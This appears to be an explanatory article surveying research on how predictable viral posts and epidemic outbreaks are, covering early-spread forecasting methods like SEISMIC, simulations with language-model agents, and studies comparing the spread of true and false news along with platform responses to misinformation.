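Holme and Takaguchi (2014), in *Time evolution of predictability of epidemics on networks*, had already measured how much chance affects the size of simulated outbreaks. They simulated diseases among 2,500 people, stopped each outbreak at successive moments, and ran 1,000 continuations from the same state. The final sizes differed even though the researchers knew the state of every person. These differences shrank roughly exponentially, or faster, as the outbreak went on. This helps explain why peeking works so well,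 since chance has already determined part of the outcome by the time the forecaster looks.

The general pattern of an epidemic can be much easier to predict than its details. Xu and colleagues' 2025 review of predictability describes simulations by Colizza and coauthors of diseases spread by air travel. Individual infections were random, but the diseases repeatedly followed the same main routes. Outbreaks that began at a major hub airport were less predictable than those that began in a smaller city, because they could branch out in more directions. In the Twitter simulation, knowing that a seed user is a hub instead helps prediction a great deal, but the task there is to predict how many people an item reaches, not which ones.

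Luck still affects a single cascade in a larger population. *Intrinsic Unpredictability of Epidemic Outbreaks on Networks* (Iwai and Sasa, 2013) studied a disease just infectious enough to cause large outbreaks. When the disease starts from one person, it either dies out early or infects a predictable share of the population. Nobody can be sure in advance which will happen, even in an infinitely large network. If the infection rate is 10% above the tipping point, about one outbreak in ten takes off. The uncertainty disappears if a fixed share of the population is infected at the start, because so many separate chains of infection will not all die out.

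This distinction is important for *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, November 2026), which simulated networks of 1,000 agents that each used a language model to decide whether to share a political post. Each agent saw the post, how many contacts it had, and how many of them had shared it. The researchers first measured how often a single agent chose to share in each situation, which took about two million queries per post. They then used these probabilities to predict what fraction of the network would share the post.

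The predictions closely matched the average of 100 simulated cascades and usually captured the point at which a post began to spread through most of the network. They were much worse when the researchers ignored how many contacts an agent had. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but did so far more often when 20 of its 100 contacts had.

Baumann and Starnini were predicting the typical reach of cascades that began with 2% to 26% of the agents already sharing the post. Under these conditions, single cascades were usually predictable too. The median standard error of the averages was 0.001, which for 100 runs implies that the final share typically varied by about one percentage point from run to run. Near the tipping points, where "single runs either ignite or not", the largest standard error was 0.04, which implies a variation of about 40 percentage points.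 Some of this variation came from differences between the networks and between the starting agents rather than from luck.

The study used one small language model, one prompt and four posts, and it didn't test cascades that start from a single agent. Researchers could run such a test because they can rerun a network of agents from the same starting point as often as they like. They could then calculate R² as Martin and colleagues did, but with agents that respond to the actual content of a post.

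## What the limit means for forecasting viral posts and misinformation

### Forecasting averages

The average performance of a large batch of posts is often predictable even when nobody can tell which post will spread. In the earlier example, posts of quality A get either 0 or 4 reposts, so a forecast of 2 is always wrong by 2. But someone who publishes 100 of these posts can expect about 200 reposts in total, and will usually get within about 20 of that, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Real cascades are much more skewed, so it takes far more posts for the average to become predictable. Still, the 2011 Twitter study predicted group averages almost perfectly while doing much worse on individual users.

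Bakshy and colleagues took this as a reason for marketers to pay many ordinary users instead of a few stars. They imagined a marketer who pays a fixed cost to recruit each person, plus one cent per follower for a post. Before the recruiting cost, a post from someone with a million followers costs $10,000. If recruiting is free, the same money buys posts from 10,000 people with 100 followers each. If recruiting costs $100 per person, the total cost of hiring the star would cover only about 100 of them. Under a wide range of such costs, people with average or below-average influence produced the most reposts per dollar, but stars were the better choice when recruiting was expensive. The calculation assumes that paid posts spread as well as links people chose to share themselves, which may be optimistic.

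In his book *Everything Is Obvious* (2011), Watts advises people who can't forecast reliably to rely less on prediction and get better at measuring and reacting to what is happening. One of his examples is the clothing company Zara, which makes small batches of many styles, sees what sells, and makes more of it. This approach suits online posts better than films because posts cost little to produce.

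### Watching the first reposts

Measuring a post's early spread and reacting to it is a form of peeking, which works well. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 public photos that people and organisations uploaded to Facebook in June 2013 and that received at least five reshares. Their model used the first five reshares to predict whether a photo would reach ten.

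"Can Cascades Be Predicted?" tested whether a model could tell which Facebook photos with five reshares would reach ten. Ten was chosen because about half of the photos got there. If cascade sizes follow a power law with exponent α, the median final size of cascades that have reached size k is 2^(1/(α−1)) times k. On Facebook α was about 2, so the median was about 2k, and guessing whether a cascade would double would be right about half the time at any k. The model was right 79.5% of the time. It was right 78% of the time using only the timing of the views and reshares, and 56% using only the content of the photo and its caption.

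The forecasts also improved as cascades grew. It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with 5 would reach 10.

Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, predicted the final number of retweets instead of a yes or no. Leaving out some later corrections, their forecast is

final size = R + pN / (1 − pn)

R is the number of retweets so far, and p is the current chance that a follower who receives the tweet will retweet it. N is the number of followers who have received it but have not yet had time to react, and n is the average number of followers per retweeter. The expected number of retweets from those N followers is therefore pN. Each of these retweets leads to pn more on average, so pn is a reproduction number. Dividing pN by 1 − pn adds the retweets from all later rounds, as in the branching process described earlier.

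Suppose a tweet has 100 retweets and 40,000 followers have yet to react. Each follower has a probability p = 0.001 of retweeting, and each retweet reaches an average of n = 200 more followers. The 40,000 followers should produce 40 retweets. Including the later retweets that these lead to, the total becomes 40/(1 − pn) = 40/0.8 = 50, so the forecast is 150 retweets overall. If pn is 1 or more, the formula gives no finite answer, and the method can't make a forecast until spreading slows enough to bring pn below 1.

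Zhao and colleagues tested this on Twitter data from October and November 2011. The median error was 25% after ten minutes and 15% after an hour, when the error was still above 62% for one tweet in twenty. All of the tweets had at least 50 retweets, which is very unusual.

Shulman and colleagues show how much of this success comes from the speed of early adoption alone. For items with at least five adopters, their models used data on the first five to predict whether an item would end up in the more popular half. The predictions were right 83% of the time for links on Twitter, 81% for songs on Last.fm, 75% for photos on Flickr and 73% for books on Goodreads. Predictions based only on the time until the fifth adoption were right more than 70% of the time on every site. A model trained on the timing of adoptions on one site worked almost as well on the others.

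The researchers then compared only items that had reached exactly five adoptions within the same period, such as one day on Flickr or 15 days on Goodreads. Accuracy fell below 65% on Last.fm, Flickr and Goodreads. They had too little data to run this test on Twitter, so the results do not show a fall from 83%. They suggest that when items initially spread at the same speed, information about the early adopters and their connections helps fairly little in predicting later popularity.

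Recent models also predict virality better once a post has been up for longer. In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) trained a model on memes from March to mid-May 2025 and tested it on memes from the rest of May. Fewer than 5% counted as viral. Their score was roughly the share of flagged memes that went viral, averaged over all possible cutoffs for flagging, so guessing would score about 0.05. Their best model scored 0.43 with data from a meme's first 30 minutes and 0.80 with data from its first seven hours.

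Models that used only a meme's content scored no higher than 0.13. Dogan and colleagues call this a "Content Ceiling", but as with the 2016 test, it is the best result among the models they tried, not a proven maximum. Models that used information about the author and the community reached 0.35. That result isn't purely ex-ante either, because the information included how long the meme had stayed in Reddit's list of new posts and whether it had moved to a more prominent list.

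Better models can clearly still improve peeking, which means forecasting from a post's early spread. In *AutoCas*, Zheng, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the record of who had reposted an item and when, converted into a form it could process like text. With half an hour of data on Weibo posts, the model's squared error on a logarithmic scale was 0.78, compared with 2.31 for the best earlier method. With a day of Twitter data, the errors were 2.19 and 6.38.

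### Why peeking doesn't refute the limit

Cheng and colleagues present their results partly as an answer to claims that cascades are inherently unpredictable. The results are good evidence against the claim that nobody can predict a cascade until it is large, since the predictions use only the first five reshares. But they don't test the ex-ante limit, because chance has already had some effect on the cascade by the fifth reshare.

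Identical photos can differ widely in success, but a forecaster who sees how each copy starts to spread can still predict much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues found 983 photos that people had uploaded more than once, with 38,073 uploads in all. Usually one or a few copies of a photo received most of the reshares. After seeing how each copy started to spread, their model could pick the most successful of ten copies about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

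This is a natural but less controlled version of the music experiment. Different people uploaded the copies at different times, and earlier copies had an advantage, so some of the variation came from skill in the broad sense that Martin and colleagues use.

Studies that look at a post's early reposts before predicting its spread also leave out the great majority of posts, which get few reposts or none. A method that waits for five or fifty reposts does not have to predict which posts will start spreading, and that may be the hardest part. Median error describes the error for a typical tweet, so it is not comparable with R².

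The limit matters most to someone who has to decide what to write or which post to pay for before seeing how it spreads. A platform's moderators are less affected because they can usually wait ten minutes and see how a post is spreading.

### True and false news

The 2016 study does not examine misinformation. It didn't record whether posts were true, so anything it implies about false news is an inference.

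The best-known evidence on how false news spreads comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). They collected about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017 of claims checked by at least one of six fact-checking organisations. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached 1,000 to 100,000. The people who spread false claims had fewer followers on average, so bigger audiences don't explain the difference. After adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones.

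Fact-checkers choose claims selectively and may prefer ones that are already attracting attention. To test for this, three students checked a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the pattern was the same. But both samples consist of rumours and mostly leave out ordinary news that nobody questioned, so the result doesn't show that false posts outperform true posts in general.

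Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false news spread through longer chains of people than true news did. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data and found that nearly all of the difference in shape disappeared when they compared true and false cascades of the same size. The false cascades were larger, and larger cascades tend to be both deeper and broader. As Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* explains, a false story is more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but stories that reach that many people spread in much the same way whether they are true or false.

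Juul and Ugander consider this consistent with true and false news spreading by similar mechanisms and differing mainly in how infectious they are. There is some evidence that the difference is more complicated. In *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022) analysed 126,301 Twitter cascades and found that sharing falls faster with age for false rumours than for true ones, but more slowly with each further step from the original poster. A single fixed infectiousness for each post would not produce that pattern, even if the cascades' final shapes look alike.

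If false posts differ from true ones only in being somewhat more infectious, they can spread more on average while the next large cascade remains hard to identify. Take the simple branching process again and suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all posts are true with an R0 of 0.5 and half are false with an R0 of 0.6. The average cascade sizes are then 2 for true posts and 2.5 for false ones, a difference of 25%. But sizes vary so much by chance within each group that knowing whether a post is true accounts for less than 1% of the variation in size. Neither Vosoughi and colleagues nor Juul and Ugander tested how well anyone could forecast a false cascade, so this conclusion remains an inference from the two lines of research.

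### Catching single posts or slowing them all

A platform that wants to limit false news could try to catch the most dangerous posts early. This is more realistic than the ex-ante limit suggests, because the platform can observe how a post first spreads. Zhao and colleagues' method produced a list of 500 tweets that included 78 of the 100 most retweeted, identifying them within ten minutes of posting. Fact-checkers could start with such a list, although most of the tweets on it would not reach the top 100 and the method does not identify which are false.

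The checking also has to be fast. In Zhao and colleagues' data, tweets received 75% of their retweets in the first six hours on average. A warning that arrived after six hours would come too late for most of the spread, even if it stopped all further retweets. The tweets in that data had at least 50 retweets, so they are the kind of post a moderator would worry about.

The alternative is to make false posts less infectious in general, which doesn't require predicting which ones will take off. In the branching process, lowering R0 from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the average cascade size by only a fifth but makes cascades of 50 or more people over 50 times rarer. The effect on a real network would probably be much smaller, since a single account with many followers can produce a large cascade. Still, a modest reduction in sharing could prevent a disproportionate number of large cascades.

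Ugander prefers this approach. In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread*, he cites work by psychologists in which asking people to think about accuracy before sharing reduced the spread of false news but not of real news. He argues that restraining hubs, or warning people about stories that have passed through long chains, would be ineffective because it would slow true and false news equally.

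True and false cascades of equal size look alike, but the false ones in this data were larger, so a measure that affects only very large or deep cascades would affect more false news than true. Vosoughi and colleagues found no true cascade deeper than ten steps, while some false ones reached 19. A warning added after the tenth step would not have appeared on any true story in their sample. But few cascades get that deep, and those that do have already spread a long way.

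Depth is also hard to measure because researchers have to infer who passed a tweet to whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) notes that the potential for error increases with the size of the cascade.

### Who sees misinformation

A large number of reposts doesn't necessarily mean much harm. Budak, Nyhan, Watts and two colleagues argue in their 2024 *Nature* review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, that public debate exaggerates how much misinformation people see. They conclude that exposure is low on average and concentrated in a small group who often seek such content out. For example, around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. They also conclude that recommendation algorithms tend to push people towards more moderate content, and show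 extreme content mainly to those who have looked for it.

Budak and colleagues base their argument on measurements of what people see, so it does not depend on whether cascades are predictable. It does affect how to interpret cascade studies, because reposting is public and most reading is private. They cite a study of Facebook in which 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. A researcher who counts only widely shared links would overestimate how much false news people read.

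Budak and colleagues recommend holding platforms accountable for exposure to false content among its heaviest consumers. If they are right, a platform may not need to know which post will go viral. It could look at which people repeatedly see false content and which accounts supply it, because averages over many posts are easier to forecast than the spread of a single post. This is again an inference, which neither the review nor the 2016 study tested.

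One objection is that low exposure to false claims doesn't show that misleading content in general does little harm. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), in which Jennifer Allen, Watts and David Rand estimated that vaccine-skeptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation. Much of the harm may come from accurate but misleading stories, which fact-checks and most studies comparing true and false cascades would miss.

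### Ranked feeds

Martin and colleagues studied tweets from February 2015, when Twitter still mostly showed people the newest posts from accounts they followed. Twitter introduced a ranked timeline a year later, and X now also recommends many posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. A model in which posts spread only from people to their followers therefore describes X today less accurately than it described Twitter in 2015.

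Ranking could make success more or less predictable. If a feed promotes posts that get a quick response, a little early luck can lead to a large audience, which would make success harder to predict. The music experiment is consistent with this, since success varied more between worlds when the website sorted songs by popularity. But a feed that accurately predicts what each reader will like could show a strong post by an unknown author to interested readers. Content would then matter more and the author's followers less.

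Ranking also affects peeking. Zhao and colleagues used data from 2011 to estimate how quickly people react to a tweet. A tweet's place in the feed then depended mainly on its age, so anyone using their method now would have to redo the estimate. And if a platform promotes the posts that its model expects to succeed, the promotion makes those forecasts more likely to come true.

Unlike any outside forecaster in 2015, the platform knows how its feed ranks posts and can change how many people see each one. Part of what looks like luck to the person posting is therefore the platform's decision.
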